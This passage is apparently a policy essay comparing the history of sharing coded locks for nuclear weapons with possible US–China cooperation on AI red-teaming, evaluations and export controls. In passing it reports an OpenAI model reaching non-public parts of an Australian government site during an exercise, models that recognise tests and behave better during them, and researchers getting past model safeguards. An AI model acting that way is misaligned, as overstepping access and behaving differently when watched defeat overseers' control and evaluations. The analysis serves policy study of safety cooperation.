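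If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, countries without regular contact should try to copy complex devices and fail, whereas if the main obstacle is fear of revealing secrets, nobody will offer them the devices in the first place. Ding's four cases fit the second prediction much better.

### A coded lock on a bomb

The theory centres on the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Without the code, nobody can arm the weapon, including the soldiers who guard it. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) traces the locks to American worries about allies. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion, and wasn't sure it could stop the host countries from using them. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962.

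American commanders at first resisted the lock because they resented the suggestion that their own troops might misuse the weapons and worried that it would make a weapon less reliable. They later accepted it because a locked weapon could stand near the front line without much risk that Soviet troops would capture and use it. The lock made each weapon safer but also made bolder deployment acceptable, so a government might hesitate to give the same device to an enemy.

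The earliest type, Category A, was an electromechanical switch that accepted a single four-digit code. If nothing limited the number of guesses, a thief trying one every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours. Bellovin reports that people could also bypass the early locks, though with difficulty. Some of the locks carried false markings to mislead anyone who didn't have the manual.

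Category F, the newest type of lock Bellovin describes, is much harder to defeat, and as far as he could tell, nobody can bypass it. Recent locks use codes of six or twelve digits, and too many wrong entries permanently disable the weapon. A thief with ten guesses at a twelve-digit code would have one chance in 100 billion. The locks also accept separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, for testing and for changing the code.

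This last property is probably why the newer lock is so hard to design. A thief with tools can bypass a simple switch by running another wire around it. The designer has to block something that every detonation depends on, and keep intruders from reaching it through the casing. Bellovin suspects that the locks interrupt the high-voltage supply to the detonators. He had to learn how bombs work before he could understand how to protect them. A foreign adviser would face the same problem, because she could hardly help a laboratory fit such a lock without learning about its warheads, and she might reveal something about American ones through her questions.

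Bellovin searched libraries, read technical papers from Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, and requested government documents. He still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. Officials had blacked out parts of the documents, so his failure doesn't show that the knowledge is tacit. For an outsider, the details of Category F locks are mainly concealed knowledge, whatever additional skill it takes to build one.

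### What reached the Soviet Union

In Ding's first case, covering 1961 to 1963, the Soviet Union learned the concept of the lock from a public speech and a conference. This is plausible because the concept is simple. The weapon cannot be used without a code that somebody else holds. Soviet engineers could build electromechanical switches without American help, and a lock they made themselves had the advantage that no American could know how to open it.

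It is less clear what the Soviet Union did with the idea. According to Bellovin, the United States offered the Soviets the technology in 1971, but they declined, preferring to have the military, the KGB and a political officer watch one another. This account comes from one line in a set of slides. It doesn't contradict Ding's claim that the concept reached the Soviets, but it does show that a country can learn about a safety device without wanting it. Perhaps the Soviets had built their own locks by then, or perhaps they trusted guards more than technical controls.

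The Americans were slow to use the locks too. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock. Missiles at home had a launch code by then, but it was 00000000. In 1981, half of the locks in use were still mechanical combination locks. The United States had the idea and its laboratories had the skill, so the delay must have had other causes. The military's early resistance is an obvious candidate.

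### China asked first

Ding dates his Chinese case from 1990 to 1999, but China had asked for help with the locks years earlier. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker describes how the request reached Washington. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped propose the exchange with China, so he has an interest in showing that it was worthwhile. He also saw more of it than almost any other American.

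In 1982 one of his predecessors, Harold Agnew, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. They asked him many questions about American weapons, most of which he avoided answering. They also asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew passed the request on to the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories. Its officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

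The treaty bars recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. It recognises any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and China first did so in 1964. The legal objection was therefore weaker for China than it would be for Pakistan, which did not test a weapon until 1998. In any case, the refusal had nothing to do with whether Chinese engineers could have understood the lock.

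Personal contact grew over the following decade. Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos in 1988, and an American group toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990. The Chinese showed this group a great deal, although they knew that three of the five visitors had links to American intelligence. In 1994 Hecker went to China twice, and on the second trip he took four colleagues to the main weapons laboratory in Mianyang. His hosts were candid about many things, but they didn't tell him about a nuclear test that China carried out that same week, and he learned of it only later.

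Hecker and his colleagues concluded from these visits that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. They also did not seem to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive would not produce a significant nuclear yield. The Chinese scientists said they were interested in making the weapons safer by design. Hecker recommended that the laboratories work together on this and on basic science, which he considered the best place to start building trust.

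The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, which took warhead safety off the agenda about four years before the scandal that ended the exchange. A group from six government bodies supervised the laboratories' contacts with China, partly because many officials feared Chinese espionage. Hecker says the weapons scientists lost the close ties they had formed and could not follow up the research they had discussed.

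In Ding's account, the Chinese side confused the locks with another system, which suggests how much the two sides still had to explain to each other. The mistake is easy to make because a modern warhead contains several devices that prevent it from going off. Bellovin describes one that requires a 24-bit signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. The designers don't need to keep this signal secret, because the device guards against accidents and not, like a PAL, against unauthorized use. An engineer who confused the two might ask for the wrong help and get an honest answer that was of no use.

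This is mismatched salience, and it partly supports the case for contact. People who talk to each other can discover such a confusion within minutes, whereas the author of a manual may not think to prevent it. But once someone has noticed it, a labelled diagram should clear it up, so the mistake doesn't show that Chinese engineers would have failed to build the lock from a good description.

### How the exchange ended

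The American and Chinese laboratories held five large workshops in the programme's first two years. Their most important joint activity was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where they showed Chinese officials and managers a complete system for protecting nuclear materials. The demonstration did not involve locks on weapons.

In the same year, the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether American satellite companies had given missile technology to China. The committee soon extended its inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report of 1999 concluded that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads, and the *New York Times* pointed to Los Alamos as the source. The exchange collapsed as American officials discouraged contact with the Chinese and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the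 American weapons laboratories.

Stanford scholars criticised the report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through spying, but thought China was more likely to have used it to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. Hecker notes that the panel also recognised that contacts between the laboratories could help with safety and the control of weapons, and wanted them assessed separately. By then, hardly anyone in Washington wanted to defend such contacts.

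The report humiliated people on the Chinese side as well. Many Chinese readers believed that their country's celebrated weapons scientists had copied American work, and even some of the scientists' relatives seemed to agree. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange after 2003, the Chinese general Qian Shaojun insisted that the Americans first state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The American administrator in charge could get his government to accept "legal" but not the claim of mutual benefit, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

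Civilian contact survived and seems to have accomplished a good deal. At a Beijing nuclear institute in 1994, Hecker found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". He has since visited China about 40 times and describes a dramatic improvement. Chinese specialists took American courses and worked for long periods at American laboratories, and some of them later laid the foundation of China's system for tracking nuclear materials. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 Chinese facilities. This is reasonable evidence that contact helps people learn a complicated safety practice, although China was also growing richer, joining international bodies and modernising its whole nuclear industry.

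It is less clear whether any of this reached the weapons sites. Hecker first writes that he isn't sure how much the sites adopted, because the Americans had lost their direct connection, but later says that the sites were able to benefit through China's civilian institutes. If the later statement is right, Chinese engineers passed the methods to one another with no Americans present, and one well-connected institute served many others that lacked such contacts.

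China also improved its warheads during the years when the American programme excluded warhead safety. It claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in a test in July 1996. Chinese laboratories may have used stolen information or had help from Russia, whose weapons institutes began working with them in 1992. In 1994 Hecker's team guessed that Russia might also have helped China with coded locks. That guess now looks weaker, because his recent review of Russian sources suggests that the cooperation concentrated on weapons science rather than on safety and security.

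Official cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China has since broken down. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held a Track II dialogue with two Chinese bodies near Beijing in July 2026. Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings between experts whose governments disagree or are not talking. Such meetings can keep people in touch, but an engineer would need much more than two days of discussion to learn how to build a Category F lock.

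### Pakistan and Russia

Ding's third case is Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons, and Americans had reason to want them under tight control, especially after the attacks of September 2001. But the United States did not try to transfer its complex locks. Ding's theory explains this by the lack of regular contact between the two countries' engineers. The non-proliferation treaty is at least as good an explanation, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Pakistan would also have had reason to suspect that the locks would give the United States a way to disable Pakistani weapons.

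Russia is the only one of the four where the two sides seriously tried to share complex methods. From 1994 to 2007, American and Russian scientists met regularly under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange to discuss how to protect warheads. They had to do this without revealing how the warheads worked. One solution Ding describes is "negative guidance", in which a scientist warns a colleague away from an approach that won't work without disclosing the one that does.

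This is a clever way to pass on experience, but it would be hard to do in a published paper because the warning depends on what the other person is considering. She also has to trust that the warning isn't a trick. In the sapphire experiments, the Glasgow group needed trust mainly to keep working at a difficult measurement. The nuclear scientists also had to trust each other not to misuse what they heard.

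But negative guidance gives away more than it may seem to. Suppose a laboratory has eight equally promising designs for a lock, only one of which works, and each takes six months to test. If it tested them in random order, it would need an average of 4.5 tests, or 27 months. If a foreign colleague ruled out four of the bad designs, the average would fall to 2.5 tests, or 15 months, saving the laboratory a year even though the colleague hadn't described a single component. The Jeremiah panel thought China had gained from espionage in much the same way, because the stolen information let it "focus down critical paths". Any effective hint about safety will save time, and when the same knowledge also helps to build weapons, the donor has to decide whether saving the recipient that time is worth it.

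### What four cases can support

| Case | What the United States might have shared | Contact between engineers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Slight | The idea got across |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex locks | Growing, then cut off | No transfer attempted |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Little | No transfer attempted |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods of protecting warheads | Regular | The exchange went ahead |

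Ding's theory predicts the pattern in the table. But no country in the four cases received a full description of a complex lock, tried to build one without help and failed. Such a case would be the strongest evidence that tacit knowledge matters. The nearest example is the slow Soviet copy of the atomic bomb, though a bomb is a much larger project than a lock.

The cases of China and Pakistan show that the United States would not share complex safety technology with countries it did not trust, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those countries could have learned to use it. Better evidence might exist in Chinese archives, if Chinese engineers tried to build a modern lock after Agnew's visit and recorded what went wrong.

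The Russian case is encouraging, but other things besides contact set it apart. Hecker says the Americans worked with the Russians as peers. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with about 45 for China. Russian scientists were therefore better prepared to understand a hint, and the Americans had less reason to fear that a careless remark would teach them something important. Russia's economic collapse had also left its laboratories short of money, and the US government was alarmed at what might happen to the weapons.

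Regular contact may also have been a result of political willingness to share, not an independent cause of sharing. Governments let engineers meet often when they have already decided that some sharing is acceptable. The American government gave its laboratories a fair amount of freedom in Russia but supervised them closely in China. If it had been equally relaxed about both, contact with China might have become regular and the transfer might have followed. We can't tell from the four cases whether the contact itself would have mattered or would only have been a sign that the American government was no longer worried about sharing.

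The nuclear scientists may still have been right about tacit knowledge. Hecker believes that China cared more about how American laboratories worked than about any particular weapon design. He thinks Chinese scientists who returned from the United States brought back habits such as checking computer models carefully against experiments. China's weapons laboratory later opened its own graduate school, which he says was partly meant to keep tacit knowledge from disappearing as older scientists retired.

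That account should worry supporters of contact as much as it encourages them. If visitors absorb a laboratory's way of working, they will use it for whatever they do next. A better understanding of how to run experiments helps a weapons designer make bombs that won't explode by accident, but also lighter bombs that fit more easily on missiles.

### Simple and complex locks in AI safety

Some AI safety methods resemble the Category A lock, because a lab that hears the idea can make its own version. Examples include checking that a test machine can't reach the internet, testing a model both with and without its safeguards, and planting a flaw in a model to see whether the testers find it, though this last method takes more work to do well. Labs can adopt these methods without visiting each other, but a lab that knows about them may still neglect them, as the United States neglected its launch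 code by leaving it at eight zeros.

The nearest equivalent to Category F is probably a safeguard that engineers have to build deep into a developer's systems. A monitor that stops a model when it does something dangerous during training has to cover every way the model can act. To find gaps in that coverage, an outside adviser would need to see how the developer trains its models, which the developer wants to hide. Advanced elicitation raises a similar difficulty, because the skill that helps a lab measure how dangerous a model is also helps it make a better product.

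Ding's division into simple and complex combines how difficult a method is to learn with how much it exposes. These were hard to separate in nuclear weapons, but in AI one often occurs without the other. Judging borderline answers may take months to learn, yet two teams could practise on the same open-weight model without showing each other anything of their own. An unpublished attack, by contrast, can be a single line that anybody could use but that its owner has good reason to keep private.

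RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) pays most attention to the risk of exposing American technology. It cites the Soviet lock case to argue that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer. But it suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, and that the two countries could focus on risk-management protocols or incident reporting. This would protect American technology, but a protocol alone may teach Chinese labs little about the judgement needed to apply it. Incident reports look more promising for both protecting technology and teaching judgement. Anthropic's report on its security tests, for example, showed other labs what to check but probably revealed very little about how to build a model like Claude.

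## Direct contact between Western and Chinese AI labs

A lab can learn what to check from another lab's incident report, but learning how an experienced tester decides that an odd transcript deserves a second look probably requires closer contact with the tester. Some forms of contact are much closer than others, and the closer ones usually expose more of the host lab's work.

| Form of contact | What the learner sees | What it can convey | What the host exposes |
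|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Whatever the other side chooses to say | Warnings, shared terms, a person to call | Little |
| Joint tests at a distance | Scores, and sometimes code and transcripts | Overlooked settings, disagreements about marking | Weaknesses of the model tested |
| Visits | Experts at work for some days | Demonstrations, habits nobody thought to mention | Tools and perhaps unreleased work |
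| Secondments | Ordinary work for months | Judgement about hunches, warnings and when to stop | Much of how the lab operates |
| Embedded evaluators | Ordinary work plus internal records | The same judgement, with other labs for comparison | Whatever the contract allows, possibly a great deal |

The ranking is rough, because two teams that go through the same transcripts line by line over video may learn more than visitors who get a tour and a slide show. Some of the laser builders let visitors see only part of the apparatus. Time matters too, since the Glasgow physicists needed several week-long visits spread over a year before they could measure a high Q.

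The forms of contact also differ in who learns. An engineer on secondment takes what she has learned back to her own lab. An embedded evaluator works inside a company to assess it for outsiders, so anything she teaches is incidental, and it reaches a second company only if she later works there too.

Talks can help pass on a skill by clearing up misunderstandings, such as China's confusion about nuclear locks. They work best when the learner already knows what is going wrong and can ask about it.

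### Two American rivals test each other's models

The best-known exercise between competing AI developers took place entirely in the United States. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests.

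The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of OpenAI's factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests.

OpenAI cautioned that the exercise did not aim at an exact comparison. A fair comparison was difficult because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's and had different access to them. A team that has spent a year with a model has learned how to elicit its best performance, and may underestimate a model it has used for a few weeks.

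Each company saw how its models did on tests it hadn't designed, and the models' refusals revealed a disagreement over how much caution is too much. But the exercise didn't require anyone from OpenAI to work in person with anyone from Anthropic. In the table above it counts as a joint test at a distance, and a fairly distant one, since each company ran its own tests by its own methods. It is good evidence that competitors can learn about each other's models this way, but there is much less evidence that either company became better at testing.

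*Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A company can evidently keep giving a rival access for safety work while ending it for other purposes, at least when both companies are in the same country and no government objects.

Embedded evaluators would go further, because they could have the deep access to a developer's systems that METR thought outsiders needed. They could read the attacks that testers abandoned and hear the testers argue over borderline answers. But a promise to host evaluators isn't evidence that any skill has spread, and close partners can miss the same fault, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular.

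A Chinese lab would benefit from this arrangement only if the same evaluators also worked in China. Any organisation doing this would need the trust of two governments and several companies, and it isn't obvious who has it. A body from a third country, perhaps Singapore, would have the best chance.

### What exists between the two countries

Western and Chinese scientists have met unofficially since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such meetings help people get to know each other, and those contacts may be useful in a crisis. But the participants mostly discuss and draft statements, and do not red-team models together.

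Western and Chinese AI safety institutes have less contact than they could. RAND wrote in January 2025 that China had no official national body like the American AI Safety Institute, though several Chinese institutions were doing similar work and their leading staff had called for international cooperation. The following month, a group of these institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. This gave Western institutes a counterpart, but no Chinese institute took part in their third joint test of AI agents.

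The governments have recently talked more than the labs. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that they held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges, but that he also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

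The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the November exchange to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention model testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

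It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. These reports do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. The governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

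Even if officials exchanged best practices, a finance minister and a vice premier couldn't teach each other to red-team. They could swap documents, which would help with knowledge that is merely unwritten or unpublished. They could also let their engineers meet, which may be the most valuable thing the dialogue could produce.

On the incident channel, the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks how the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the US and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a call, so one might mistake an accident for an attack.

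In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual's records. If the site had been Chinese, some officials would have wanted Washington to call Beijing at once, while others would first have wanted to know whether the model had taken anything. A written threshold for when to call would settle the easy cases. For the rest, officials from both countries could work through a dozen invented incidents together and see where they disagree. This would teach each side something about how the other recognises a serious warning, without requiring anyone to reveal how a model works.

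According to the participants' public descriptions, none of these channels involves Western and Chinese testers watching each other work. People move across the Pacific for jobs, and American labs employ foreign nationals, but this is hiring rather than contact between labs.

### What a visitor might take home

The strongest reason for keeping it this way is that safety knowledge often has other uses. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A developer can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but also to make it follow a government's ideology.

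Evaluations can be repurposed too. A good test of hacking ability contains realistic tasks and software that checks whether an attack worked. A developer can use the same test to teach hacking by rewarding a model during training each time it passes. The better the tasks, the more useful they are for this purpose. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. RAND notes that such efficiency would particularly help Chinese developers, since export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

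A visitor may also learn about a company's weaknesses. If she watches it respond to an alarm, she learns what sets off the alarm and can infer what doesn't. A working attack is even easier to take home. American companies run these risks with each other too, but one that abuses a rival's trust can be sued in an American court.

RAND therefore prefers risk-management topics, such as the thresholds at which an ability becomes worrying or how to run a safety institute, to technical ones. It also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND was writing, China's three AI regulations all required some form of it, while American policymakers were still debating how to design such a system.

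Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risk of cooperating depends on the area. They ask how far work in each area could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement) may be suitable areas for cooperation.

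The two analyses agree on protocols but not on verification, which is technical. Bucknall and colleagues have the better approach, because whether information is technical is a poor guide to whether it is sensitive. For example, the number of failed attempts before an attack succeeds is technical but reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. A company might guard a frank account of why its managers overruled its safety team more closely than its code, even though the account is not technical.

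Neither approach puts much weight on how hard a subject is to learn from a distance. Protocols are the safest subject to discuss and among the easiest to send by email. Verification is harder to do remotely because each side would want its own engineers to take the equipment apart before relying on it, and engineers who do this together will learn from each other even if no one planned it.

RAND considers the objection that secrecy only delays skilled Chinese researchers, who will find most of the same insights anyway. It replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. The reply is fair, but a few months may also matter for safety. Suppose a Chinese lab will develop a dangerous ability in 12 months and learn to test for it properly in 18, leaving six months without a good test. A programme of visits brings the test forward by five months, but what the visitors learn also brings the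 ability forward by two. The lab now has the ability after 10 months and the test after 13, so the period without a good test falls from six months to three, and the American lead shrinks by two months.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate the disagreement. Someone who worries mostly about accidents would accept this bargain, while someone who worries mostly about a military rival would refuse it, even if both accepted the same figures. If the visits sped up the ability more than the testing, both should refuse. RAND also fears that a more reliable model would tempt China to use AI in more dangerous places, as American officials once feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

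### A paper is exempt, but a conversation may not be

American export law treats a published paper very differently from a laboratory visit. The Export Administration Regulations, the main rules for civilian and dual-use technology, generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. An American lab can therefore publish its red-teaming methods for anyone to read, including Chinese companies.

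The regulations can also cover unpublished information, including what people say aloud or learn by looking. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, among other things. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A tester from Beijing could therefore receive an export by watching an engineer work in San Francisco. The officials who wrote these rules evidently believed, like Collins, that people can learn something important from being with an expert in person.

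Much general know-how is not on the US list of controlled technologies, and an American may share it with most Chinese civilians without a licence. The restrictions are much tighter for organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign bodies it regards as a risk. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, signed safety commitments alongside OpenAI and others at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States put it on the Entity List eight months later. Zhipu's engineers can still read what American labs publish, but an American lab would probably need a licence to tell them something unpublished about testing, and the government would be unlikely to grant one.

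Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for all customers. In a second letter two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, but it exempted no one for Fable 5.

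The government claimed that access to a model counts as an export, which lawyers regarded as a new position. If the claim stands, it could cover even a remote joint test in which a Chinese tester sees only the model's answers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that a company might have to block internal tools and automated agents that send requests to such a model on a foreigner's behalf.

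The order was a response to red-teaming. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and a US company told senior officials about it. Because the order restricted who could do red-teaming, labs may hesitate to show a rival a successful attack, even in confidence.

The rules generally exempt research in science, engineering and mathematics if the researchers intend to publish the results and are free to do so. Two labs might qualify by agreeing beforehand to publish everything they learn from a joint exercise. They would have to leave out their most sensitive methods, but their testers would still work side by side and could learn from each other what they couldn't put into the paper. A careful lawyer would want the government's agreement in advance.

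Chinese law also discourages contact. The Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled technical data to a foreigner, so it too can cover a conversation. That year China also added personalised recommendation technology to a separate list of restricted exports, which suggests that it could add other AI methods. A revised counter-espionage law from 2023 protects documents and data that concern "national security and interests" without defining them precisely. An engineer in Shanghai can't easily tell whether the law covers a transcript of a model helping with a cyberattack, so she has good reason to be cautious.

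Informal pressure may matter more than any of these laws. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and labs can't start a secondment programme if the people most worth seconding don't travel.

### Exercises that expose less

Labs can design an exercise so that visitors see little they shouldn't, most easily by holding it at a neutral site. If testers from both sides work at a university in Singapore, nobody walks past a screen showing an unreleased model. The legal problem remains, because American rules also cover what an American tells a foreigner abroad. The testers also miss some of what they would learn by visiting the lab, such as how one of its own testers raises an alarm with her manager and whether the manager listens.

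The two teams also need a model to test. An open-weight model is the natural choice, since both sides can already download it and neither has to reveal its own. An independent group could hide flaws in several versions of a Qwen or Llama model and keep the list of them secret. Testers would then work in pairs, one from each side, and spend five days looking for the flaws while explaining aloud what they are trying and why. Each would see which leads the other drops and how long the other persists after repeated failures. They would have to agree on how to score partial refusals, and could learn whether the model's answers in English and Chinese need to be judged differently.

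Testers should still be able to pass on most of the skill of red-teaming under this arrangement, because the skill lies in the testers rather than the model. But testers who use only older models may not meet the problems that matter most now, such as a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. They also would not learn how to monitor a model during training, since no training run would be in progress.

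Privacy-preserving tests protect the host much better but convey less. In one design, the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads her questions onto a protected part of a computer that neither can look inside. The computer runs the test and gives out only the results they agreed to release. The evaluator never sees the model's parameters, and the developer can't train the model to pass because it never sees the questions.

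The amount of information that escapes depends on what the computer releases. Suppose the test has 300 questions, each marked as a pass or a fail. The total score has 301 possible values, so releasing only the total reveals at most about eight bits (log₂ 301 ≈ 8.2). Releasing every mark separately reveals at most 300 bits. Releasing the transcripts, at 2,000 words each, gives the evaluator 600,000 words of the model's output, which might be enough to help train a competing model.

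The count of bits is only a rough measure of danger, since a single pass on the wrong question could be a state secret. But it does show the difficulty, which is that the design withholds transcripts, and evaluators have repeatedly found their mistakes by reading them. If the Singapore institute had received only a total from its maths test, it would have known that its score was lower than the others but couldn't have found out why. A score from a sealed computer is useful for checking that a rival has kept a promise, but it won't help anyone get better at testing.

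Such a test could also conflict with recent policy. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Trump administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The organisers would have to make sure that a joint test on an American server didn't fall under the new rule.

Governments will probably also want to supervise the exercise, which could easily spoil it. American officials closely watched the nuclear laboratories' contacts with China, and today's officials might send someone to approve each topic or sit in the room. A supervisor can review slides in advance, but not the remark a tester makes when she sees a colleague about to give up too soon. If she has to ask permission first, she will probably keep quiet. It would be better to settle beforehand which models, tools and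 attacks are off limits, and let the testers talk freely about everything else.
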